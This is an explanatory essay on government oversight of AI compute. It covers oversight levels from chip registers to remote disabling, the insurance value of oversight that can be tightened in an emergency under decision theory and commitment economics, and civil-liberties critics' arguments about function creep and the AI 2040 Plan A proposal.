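# Compute oversight that can be tightened in an emergency: its insurance value and the risk of expansion

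## What light compute oversight is and how it could be tightened

Compute oversight is the monitoring or control, by a government or other authority, of the processing power ("compute") that companies use to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips. The United States already restricts who may buy the most advanced ones, and the European Union attaches extra duties to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Some proposals go further and would have an authority monitor the chips lightly now, in a way that it could tighten quickly in an emergency. Supporters value the ability to tighten as a kind of insurance, while civil-liberties critics object to it because an authority could also use it when there is no emergency. How far either side is right depends on what the overseer records and what would have to change before it could do more.

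### Chips, training and running

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. AI researchers adopted them on a large scale from about 2010, and developers of the most advanced models now connect tens of thousands of them in data centres. The usual unit for measuring AI computing capacity is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimated that the world's stock of AI chips in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

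A model is a very large set of numbers. Training means repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished numbers to compute an output from an input. One training run takes far more computation than one answer to a user, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated that most AI compute went into running models.

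That does not hold for every developer. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent at most 27% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The rest goes mainly to work other than training finished products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. An overseer who asks only about final training runs will miss most of a developer's research.

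### Why anyone can oversee compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

Large computing clusters are detectable because they need a great deal of power and cooling, and the cooling equipment sits outdoors. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate 13 large American sites that held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total at the time (*Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026*, 2025). But estimates from cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, as Jacobs notes in *A new map reveals the true scale*, and satellite images don't show who rents the chips.

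Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute can also be measured. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed it achieves, times the number of seconds. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

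Finally, very few firms supply compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the remainder, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore cover nearly every new AI chip.

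Compute is not always a good measure of danger. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins after training with fewer than 10^23 operations. Oversight of large clusters would miss a specialised model trained with so little compute, whether or not it was dangerous.

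### Six levels of oversight

"Oversight" can mean anything from a list of serial numbers to a switch that turns a data centre off. The table splits that range into six levels. Its last column draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Level | What the overseer learns | What the overseer can do to the chips | What it needs | Readiness, after Ansari |
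|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership register | Who holds which chips | Nothing | An identifier on each chip; a duty to report sales | Near-term |
| 2. Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing | Software on the chip and a network of servers, or inspectors | Near-term for software; inspections possible now |
| 3. Reported use | What owners say the chips did, in aggregate | Nothing | A reporting law; the owners' own records | Possible now |
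| 4. Verified use | Whether those reports are true | Nothing | Auditors with access to records, or chips that can prove what they ran | Inspections possible now; strong proof by chip needs research |
| 5. Limits or licences on use | Whether an owner keeps to the limit | Forbid or ration a use | A law that binds owners and cloud companies, or chips that check for a licence | Possible now through cloud companies; in hardware, needs research |
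| 6. Remote disabling | Nothing further | Stop a chip from a distance | Off-switch circuits and secret keys to control them | Needs research |

Light oversight here means levels 1 to 3, at which the overseer can only record who holds AI chips, where the chips are or, in aggregate, what they are used for.

The example for level 1 is the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues describe. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a common ledger, and an auditor could compare the ledger with the chips in a data centre. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, which might be based on tiny variations in manufacture. How to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip was still an open question when they wrote.

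Location checks can work by timing a chip's reply to a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer, so a chip can't appear close to a distant server unless someone has copied or moved its key. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The alternative is to send inspectors. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, lists periodic on-site audits among the acceptable methods, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman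 2026).

A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates the next three levels. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. In its example, a company spends 64% on research to make its models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, and leaves 7% idle. If the overseer has only the company's word for these percentages, that is level 3. The records behind the percentages reveal far more. The paper's longer version (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample log that lists each job's chip type, hours used, model and user.

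Oversight reaches level 4 when someone checks the percentages a company publishes. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that independent auditors do this. They would need to see more than the published percentages, so verified use falls outside light oversight, even though the overseer still has no power over the chips. Dean and Larsen estimate that with extra measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat, but they are estimating the performance of their own untested design.

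Chips could take over part of the checking from people through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement that proves its identity or what software it is running. The maker fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it loads basic software only if that software carries the maker's signature. The chip then computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, combines it with a fresh random number from the verifier, and signs the result. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's public records and the fingerprint against a list of approved programs. Attestation proves which program ran, but the verifier learns whether that program did anything worrying only if the approved program was written to measure it.

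Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts, which the company built to reassure cloud customers that their data is private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this commercial technology is probably enough to make a start, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Ansari is more cautious and adds that the systems covered by the survey could not yet attest jobs that run across many GPUs, as all frontier training runs do.

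Level 5 adds the power to cap research into more capable models. This cap is Larsen and Dean's second step, and in their illustration it cuts that research from 64% of the company's compute to 19%. The auditors and logs are the same as at level 4. Since most developers rent chips from a few cloud companies, a government could enforce the cap by ordering those companies to refuse certain jobs. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms. Hardware could also enforce the cap, for example through a guarantee processor, a proposed secure component beside the AI chip that checks each use against a set of rules.

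For level 6, Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Every block holds an allowance of use, which a signed licence from the authority tops up. If the licences stop coming, the allowance runs out and the chip fails. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, the design would take up to 400 million transistors, about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them.

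The levels are ordered by intrusiveness, but an authority doesn't have to adopt them one at a time. A chip with Petrie's off-switch could stop on command without ever reporting what it had been computing. That would give the authority level 6 with almost none of the data from levels 3 and 4.

### Four ways to tighten

There are four ways to tighten compute oversight. The overseer can collect more data about each chip, for example by adding location checks to a register of owners. It can also gain new powers, such as the power to impose a ceiling where it could previously only require disclosure. Either change usually moves the system up a level. The overseer can also cover more chips or let new users see the data it already has, but neither changes the level.

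A compute oversight system can stay at level 3 and still become quite different to live under. Suppose a law requires developers to report every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the legislature never amends it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would pass that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, because companies keep buying more compute. The law would then cover twenty times as many models without a vote or any new technology. The system would also stay at level 3 if the agency that receives the reports started sharing them with the police and the intelligence services.

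A cap is a technical or legal limit meant to stop oversight from rising above a stated level. It does not by itself limit coverage or users. Heim and colleagues suggest limits on the kinds of control a regulator may impose (powers), the information it may request (data) and the organisations it may regulate (coverage). Limiting who else may read the data afterwards would need a separate rule.

### The dispute as four claims

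Supporters of compute oversight do not hide that they mean to build on it. The subtitle of Lifland's proposal calls verified disclosure a "first step" toward slowing AI development, and Larsen and Dean put the ceiling directly after the disclosure. So the two sides agree that light oversight could become heavier, and they disagree about when that would happen and who would decide. Their dispute comes down to four claims:

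1. An emergency may require tightening. Something could go wrong with AI that the authorities could not handle with the data of levels 1 to 3 and no power over the chips.
2. A system built beforehand would respond better than an improvised one. The comparison is with what a government could do from a standing start, such as sending inspectors or cutting off a data centre's electricity.
3. The system is likely to expand without an emergency. It could do so in any of the four ways above, including by function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond those for which people accepted it.
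4. A cap can prevent this at acceptable cost. The main cost is lost insurance value, which is the expected harm avoided because a system can be tightened in an emergency, less the cost of keeping it. A limit that holds in ordinary times may also hold when the emergency comes.

The third claim is consistent with the first two. Someone who accepts the first but rejects the second has little reason to build anything in advance, and someone who rejects the third doesn't need a cap. If the fourth is false, people who accept the first three must either live with the risk of expansion or give up much of the insurance.

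## Decision theory: what the ability to tighten later is worth

Given some estimates, decision theory can put a value on preparing compute oversight before an emergency and show which estimates matter most. It also bears on critics' worry about expansion, because economists have long studied when a government does better if its future choices are restricted.

### The case as its proponents put it

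Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. In November 2025, a member of the Canadian parliamentary committee on privacy and access to information asked him about MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch". Bourgon conceded that governments had no political will to restrict AI development, but he wanted them to "build in the capability to have the option to do so" (official transcript, House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2025). He said the switch would not shut down all AI development, but would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to heavily restrict the most powerful general systems if they ever decided to.

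Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the same committee for remote disabling, which is level 6. He said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that AI chips already have security features and that it should be possible to shut them down at the hardware level, much as the owner of a stolen phone can disable it remotely.

MIRI's own proposal is broader. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, to be able to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority would be able to vary how long a halt lasts and which activities it forbids, and a first version of the system might cover only the United States. Their main request is that humanity "preserve the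 option to Halt", which they think people can support without agreeing that a halt is necessary. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from April 2026, says this is urgent because building the infrastructure could take years and nobody can count on a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts governments before a catastrophe.

MIRI does not want the off switch only as insurance. Barnett and Scher believe that a halt will be needed, and the shorter account recommends starting with the switch if a halt is not yet politically possible. Their argument could still be right, since someone who thinks a halt unlikely could want the means to order one. But a sceptic who agreed to help build the switch would be working with people who already want to use it. Barnett and Scher also see a medium risk that their preferred course ends in lasting authoritarian rule or some other bad permanent order, and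 they give that risk the same rating if AI companies are left largely alone. They think a switch under international control is less open to such abuse than a halt imposed by one dominant country.

Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in November 2026 that nearly every restriction milder than switching off the chips would depend on verified disclosure of how companies divide their compute. For example, if a government made companies wait some months before using a new model for their own research, auditors would have to confirm that none of a company's internal jobs ran the model and that the company had no chips the auditors didn't know about. A rule against unapproved training runs would require much the same check. A government that already had verified disclosure could therefore wait to choose a restriction until it knew more about the danger. It could also apply the restriction only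 while a company's models failed some test.

Lifland, however, wants companies to begin slowing down as soon as possible rather than leave the option unused, though he has only "medium" confidence in his arguments. Larsen and Dean write that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under much more pressure to cheat. If an overseer skipped their extra auditing measures in quiet times, its records could become unreliable just when it tightened the rules.

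### Surveillance on standby

Nick Bostrom makes an older and far more drastic version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks what would happen if we drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a weapon so easy to make that a handful of malicious people could devastate the world with it. To stop them, the police would have to catch nearly every attempt, which would require watching nearly everyone in real time.

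Bostrom's reason for building such a system early is that construction would take many years, while the warning might be very short. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction, the authorities might have only hours or days to respond. He suggests that states could choose to develop the surveillance in advance but "not initially to use those capabilities to anything like their full extent".

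He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and showing each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need. But he doubts that refusing to build one is always safer, since a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

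That last argument works only if a crisis is fairly likely or the system built during it would be much worse than the standing one, because the standing system exists whether or not a crisis comes. If the chance of a crisis is 5%, the crisis-built system would have to be more than twenty times as dangerous as the standing one for building early to reduce the overall danger. That is believable if the standing system is an ownership register and the alternative is rule by emergency decree, but hard to believe if both systems can disable chips remotely.

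Compute oversight is also much narrower than the surveillance Bostrom describes, because it monitors chips in data centres rather than people in their homes. It is closer to the partial measures he recommends as a start, such as tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology. The narrowness makes it less frightening, but it also weakens the argument from short warnings. Without compute oversight, a government can still find the largest data centres and cut off their electricity, whereas in Bostrom's scenario a government without surveillance could do almost nothing because it would not know whom to stop.

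### A worked example

The calculation depends mainly on how much better a standing system does than such improvised measures. The values below are invented to illustrate it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an emergency during the life of the system, and that the emergency would cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody acted. A standing system would avert 40% of that harm, and improvised measures 10%. The system costs 3 units to build and maintain.

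| | With a standing system | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss if nobody averts any of it (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the loss averted | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss | 30 | 45 |
| Cost of the system (*C*) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 45 |

The standing system is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.1) − 3 = 12 units. This excludes any harm from misuse and assumes no cap. A cap might lower the 40%. The value falls to zero if the chance of an emergency is 1%, if the cost is 15 units, or if the standing system averts 6 percentage points more of the loss than improvisation does.

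People who expect extinction would put the loss far above 1,000. Bourgon reminded the committee that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". With a loss of 1,000,000, the system in the example would be worth 14,997 after subtracting its cost of 3. That cost would be negligible, but the cost of a much more intrusive system would hardly matter either. Someone who assumes an enormous loss will favour the most intrusive system available if it averts even slightly more of that loss, so the calculation eventually has to include the harm from misuse.

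Honest mistakes reduce the option's value too. If the authority had a 10% chance of shutting down AI work needlessly, and that meant a loss of 50 units, the value in the example would fall from 12 units to 7. Barnett and Scher note that false alarms could be costly and leave open how to balance them against missed emergencies. The authority would also have to recognise when to use the option. Antoine Guilmain, a data-protection lawyer who testified alongside Bourgon, raised a related difficulty when he told the House of Commons committee that he could not define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on a technology that legislators were unable to define.

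### Why lead time drives the result

Most of the value in the example comes from the gap between 40% and 10%, which is largely due to timing. The lead time is the interval between when the danger becomes clear and when it is too late to act. Suppose a response averts half the loss if it is ready within the lead time, and none if it is late. A standing system that is ready in 80% of emergencies then averts 40% of the loss on average, and an improvised response that is ready in 20% averts 10%. The standing system's whole advantage comes from the 60% of emergencies in which there is time to switch a system on but not to build one.

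Both long and extremely short warnings therefore undermine the case for building early. If improvised measures were ready in 70% of emergencies, they would avert 35% of the loss, and the standing system would be worth 0.05 × 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.35) − 3 = −0.5. If emergencies were over in minutes and neither response was ever ready, the government would have wasted the 3 units spent on the standing system. Bostrom adds that the lead time can even be negative. Measures might have to be in place before everyone can see the danger, for instance because some people deny it or officials can't safely explain it in public.

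The time it takes to build a system varies widely between levels. A government that decided on remote disabling after the alarm would wait at least five and a half years, according to the estimates that Ansari cites for on-chip controls. Inspectors could reach a known data centre within days. An ownership register falls in between. A government could open one quickly, but it would start without any record of the chips that companies had already sold, some of which would be hard to trace.

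The case for building oversight early is strongest for parts that take years to build or that nobody could reconstruct later, and weak for powers that a legislature could grant in a week. Barnett and Scher list as an open question which parts of their off switch need building well in advance. This may be the most useful question on their list, because the answer would let a government get most of the insurance value without preparing every power it might someday want.

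### Building now or waiting to learn

The example compares building a system with never building one. A government can also wait and decide when it knows more, and economists have worked out what waiting is worth.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. Someone has to decide whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building is irreversible, nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land or the buildings will turn out to be, and the answer will arrive before a second chance to build. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the result. Write *W* for the later benefit of leaving the land wild and *D* for the later benefit of having developed it. The value of keeping the choice open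 is

average of max(*W*, *D*) − max(average of *W*, average of *D*).

In the first term, the owner sees the outcome and then picks the better use. In the second, the owner picks the use that looks better on average before seeing the outcome. Suppose that wild land will be worth 60, and developed land either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who must choose before knowing which keeps the land wild and gets 60. An owner who can wait develops only in the good case and gets 80 on average, so the option to wait is worth the difference, 20. The option's value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the outcome is never worse on average than choosing before. This value doesn't depend on the owner being averse to risk.

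Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investments are hard to undo but easy to put off, so a firm can wait for news about prices and costs before committing. Even a factory that would be profitable if built today can be worth postponing. Fisher shows that the two versions are mathematically the same. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should invest only when delaying the project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

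Whether this supports early compute oversight depends on which step one regards as irreversible. A civil-liberties critic would say it is building the system. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's warning that an architecture of surveillance, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle". On that view a government should hold off, as the owner of the wild land does. MIRI sees the irreversible step as letting AI development run past the point at which anyone can stop it, and in its view building the off switch keeps the choice open. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Calling a step irreversible is therefore not enough to decide the question, and one has to compare how much harm each side's mistake would do and how long it would last.

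Suppose that the 5% chance of an emergency in the worked example is an average of two equally likely possibilities, and that research over the next few years will show whether the chance is 10% or zero. Building now is still worth 12. A government that waits will build only if the chance proves to be 10%, in which case the system is worth 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.3 − 3 = 27. Waiting is therefore worth 13.5 on average, 1.5 more than building now.

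That calculation assumes that no emergency arrives during the wait. If a tenth of the total risk falls in those years, the advantage of waiting disappears, and if more does, the government should build now. Now suppose that the system could never be dismantled and that its lasting costs were 12 units rather than 3. Building now would be worth only 3 units, and waiting would be better unless more than 40% of the risk fell within the wait. The critics' case is therefore strongest when a system is hard to remove and the danger is some way off.

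Levels of oversight also differ in how easily they can be undone. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty at any time, although the overseer will still know what companies have reported. Off-switch circuits stay in the chips until their owners replace them. There is the strongest case for starting early on the parts that take longest to build, but those may also be the hardest to remove.

The government must also learn something while it waits. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, and OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise lists the opportunity to learn alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Some of what a government wants to know will become clear with time, such as whether engineers can build chip controls that resist tampering. Other facts may become clear only in the emergency itself, when it is too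 late to use them. The government can learn still others only by running an oversight system. A register would show how many chips nobody can account for, and a few years of reports would show whether the agency that receives them keeps to its limits. Light oversight is the way to answer such questions, provided that the government can still abandon it if the answers are bad.

### Binding the overseer in advance

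The analysis so far assumes that the government is a single careful decision-maker that tightens only when doing so does more good than harm. Critics do not expect it to behave that way. Even if the government is honest, its freedom to tighten creates risk for everyone else. Pindyck notes that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so stable and credible policy is important to a government that wants companies to invest. A company about to spend billions on a data centre will ask what the overseer may do to it in five years. Guilmain counted at least 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages of Canada's lapsed AI bill, so a company that read those pages could not have known what its duties would be.

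A promise to keep oversight light would help if people believed it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why they may not. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses are up, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today is one the planner will later want to abandon, even if nothing unexpected happens.

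Before the system exists, a government benefits from promising light oversight, because the promise persuades companies to register their chips and legislators to accept the law. Once the chips are registered, the government no longer needs the promise and loses little by tightening oversight. Companies that foresee this have a reason to keep chips off the register or to build abroad. The system then averts a smaller share of the loss than it would if the government could bind itself to its promise, so unlimited freedom to tighten can reduce the system's insurance value.

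Time inconsistency can also work in the other direction. A government may announce that it will tighten oversight when AI becomes dangerous and then be unwilling to do it, which would make the option to tighten worthless. Barnett and Scher expect AI to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before they think progress must stop. By then a halt would badly damage the companies and public services that rely on AI, so officials would have strong reasons to keep delaying it.

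An escape clause is more credible than a bare promise and more flexible than a fixed rule. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) analyses one for central banks. In her model, the government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. With no penalty, the banker has no real independence, but if overruling is impossible, the banker responds too little to a severe economic shock. An intermediate penalty works best. The banker then acts freely in ordinary times, and in a severe shock gives way just far enough that the government has no reason to intervene.

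A compute law could use the same device by capping oversight at level 3 and letting the government exceed the cap only if it accepts a burden, such as a public vote by a large majority and the automatic loss of the new power after some weeks. In the worked example, once an emergency is under way, the standing system averts 300 units more than improvisation does. If tightening in ordinary times were never worth more than 20 to the people in charge, any burden between 20 and 300 would deter it and still allow the emergency response. The scheme fails if the burden doesn't fall on those who decide, or if someone in office wants the power for private reasons more than an honest official would want it in a real emergency.

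Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked when a simple spending limit is the best rule. They imagined a person who knows he will be tempted to spend too much, but who will also have real needs that he can't foresee and nobody else can check. He could fix his spending in advance, leave himself free, or use a more elaborate rule, such as penalties that rise with spending. They proved that under a certain condition no rule does better than a simple limit, which in their model is a minimum amount of saving. He decides freely how much to spend up to the limit, and if a need is too large for it, he spends the full limit and no more.

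The result carries over to an overseer who alone can judge how severe an emergency is, and who gives the later costs of tightening only a fraction *β* of their proper weight. Faced with an emergency of severity *s*, this overseer responds as an unbiased one would to severity *s*/*β*. The best ceiling begins to bind at the severity *s*\* for which

average severity of all emergencies at or above *s*\* = *s*\*/*β*.

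The left side is the response that suits the group above the limit on average, and the right side is the one the biased overseer would choose at the limit. In another example with invented values, severities are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and *β* = 0.8. The ceiling then binds from a severity of about 6.7 and permits no response stronger than one suited to a severity of 8.3, even in an emergency of severity 10. With a stronger bias, *β* = 0.5, the ceiling binds from 3.3 and permits a response suited to 6.7.

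The condition limits how quickly emergencies become rarer as they become more severe. With *β* = 0.8, their likelihood can fall by no more than about 6% for each 1% increase in severity, at every severity below the point where the ceiling binds. If it falls faster, also ruling out some intermediate responses can improve the rule.

The most severe emergencies matter even more for compute. Suppose severity has no upper bound, and emergencies beyond any given level are on average more than 25% worse than that level. With *β* = 0.8, no ceiling then satisfies the equation, and the overseer should keep full discretion, because any ceiling would restrict the response too much in the rare extreme cases. Nobody has the data to tell whether AI emergencies would follow this pattern. People who fear extinction presumably think they would, which helps to explain why they are so wary of ceilings.

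Two of the model's assumptions may not fit compute oversight. First, it assumes that only the overseer can judge how severe an emergency is. If a court or an expert panel could judge this too, an escape clause tied to their finding would work better than a fixed ceiling. Second, it assumes that the overseer is biased but well-meaning, so its wish to tighten grows with the real need. An official who wants to use the system against political opponents will want to tighten it just as much when there is no emergency. A ceiling protects against such an official only to the extent that it limits the harm he can do while staying under it.

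## Theories of how limited oversight expands

Much of the critics' case holds even without corrupt officials, because honest officials and ordinary majorities could expand a light oversight system further than the people who first accepted it wanted. How likely this is depends on what would push the system from one level of oversight to the next.

### The critics' objections

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, criticizes Bostrom's idea of preventive surveillance and applies the same criticism to oversight of computing power. He argues that the science behind good and bad uses of a technology is largely the same, so an overseer can't watch only the bad uses and would have to follow researchers' work in real time. He adds that researchers who feared losing trade secrets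 would give up useful projects. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his view that, under licensing, a government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop developers who trained frontier models without permission.

Part of Thierer's argument is out of date. It relied on the claim that people can do AI research at home on standard consumer hardware. That is true of small experiments, but frontier training needs large data centres, which a government could license without monitoring home computers. His worry would apply again if later chips or methods let people train dangerous models cheaply.

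thedavidsj makes a more technical objection in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. The writer, who advised the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Bulk uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes only into power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. Because AI chips are general-purpose tools, inspectors have to look at how they are being used to tell whether the use is dangerous. The writer spent months searching for a way to identify dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

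The writer accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules, which make sellers identify their buyers (roughly level 1), but objects to control so strict that whoever ran it could entrench themselves in power, especially while democracies are weakening. The writer thinks the result could be worse than having no future at all.

Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* deals with levels 5 and 6 when they are built into the chip. Vipra expects function creep. A government that could monitor and stop dangerous computing could do the same to computing it merely found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it did not favour. Vipra also thinks the controls would defeat their own purpose by prompting other countries, above all China, to develop chips without them. Governments and companies would still keep their new power over everyone using the controlled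 chips. If Vipra is right, the insurance value would shrink over time while the risk of misuse remained.

Supporters concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercially or strategically sensitive information, economic costs, and the concentration of power in whoever controls compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically. Vipra argues that the problems of control would remain even if safeguards fully protected privacy and data.

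### The exchange over Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the critics a detailed proposal to argue with. It describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The other authors are Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, so the plan comes partly from the people who proposed verified disclosure and a ceiling on research. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

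Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises the chip rules, which include all six levels. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and prove which code they run. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. After 2030 the plan would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

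The plan gives little detail on who decides what to forbid. In one episode, American regulators object to a Chinese company's research, and the two presidents threaten each other until both countries ban it. The general rule is to ban a practice everywhere if it seems unsafe to "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is not really a procedure for deciding what to ban.

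The same critique contains the most specific version of the panopticon objection. It argues that the plan would route nearly all AI use through data centres where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. The plan predicts that the whole economy will run on AI, so a government with that access could read almost anything. A privacy rule would stop AI companies from storing what consumers ask, but its strict form would cover at most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the total. A weaker form would cover up to 100 million, and 100 billion would run with no such rule. The plan includes elaborate threats to keep both countries in the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect the privacy rule, so the critic calls the rule "completely detachable".

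Alexander, who says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he wrote a little of the plan's text, finds the talk of panopticons absurd. He compares the rules to American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove their security, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but a month's supply costs $14 and most people's lives are unaffected. He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries.

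He admits other drawbacks, including the open-weight ban and a possible tax on phones and computers if their production were heading toward about twice today's level. The reason for the tax is that someone who linked 5–10% of today's devices could train a frontier model. Makers could avoid it by redesigning their chips so that they can't train AI. He also concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the open-weight ban and leave out the parts of the plan that spread power, such as the duty to publish research.

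The comparison with medicines works for oversight of chip ownership and location, but less well for higher levels of oversight. A pharmacy's records show who received which pills, but checking what a chip computed requires examining the computation. This is thedavidsj's earlier point about uranium. Alexander's list of rules also omits the optical taps.

Alexander also argues that people already accept worse. Banks watch ordinary payments, and OpenAI staff have debated whether to report a user to the police. In January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers identify their customers' customers and certify their physical security, and as far as Alexander knows, none of the people who call Plan A dystopian objected. This example suggests that chip rules need not produce a panopticon, but also that a government can add several of them at once with almost no public argument, which is a reason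 to worry about expansion.

Some readers replying on Astral Codex Ten argued that any legal line between AI chips and other chips gives manufacturers a reason to design a chip that falls just below it. That chip would become the cheapest way to train AI, so the regulator would have to move the line. To avoid doing this every year, the regulator would move it a long way, perhaps far enough to cover nearly every computer. Others answered that AI chips are specialised enough to leave a wide margin, and that arbitrary lines are common in law. The pressure to move the line seems real, whether it comes from imitative designs or genuine rivals, but the claim that regulators would move it too far is a guess. Another reader feared the redesigned chips more than the tax, because they would amount to a lock on people's own computers. This reader would accept rules that covered only machines too powerful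 to run at home, provided that the line rose as technology improved.

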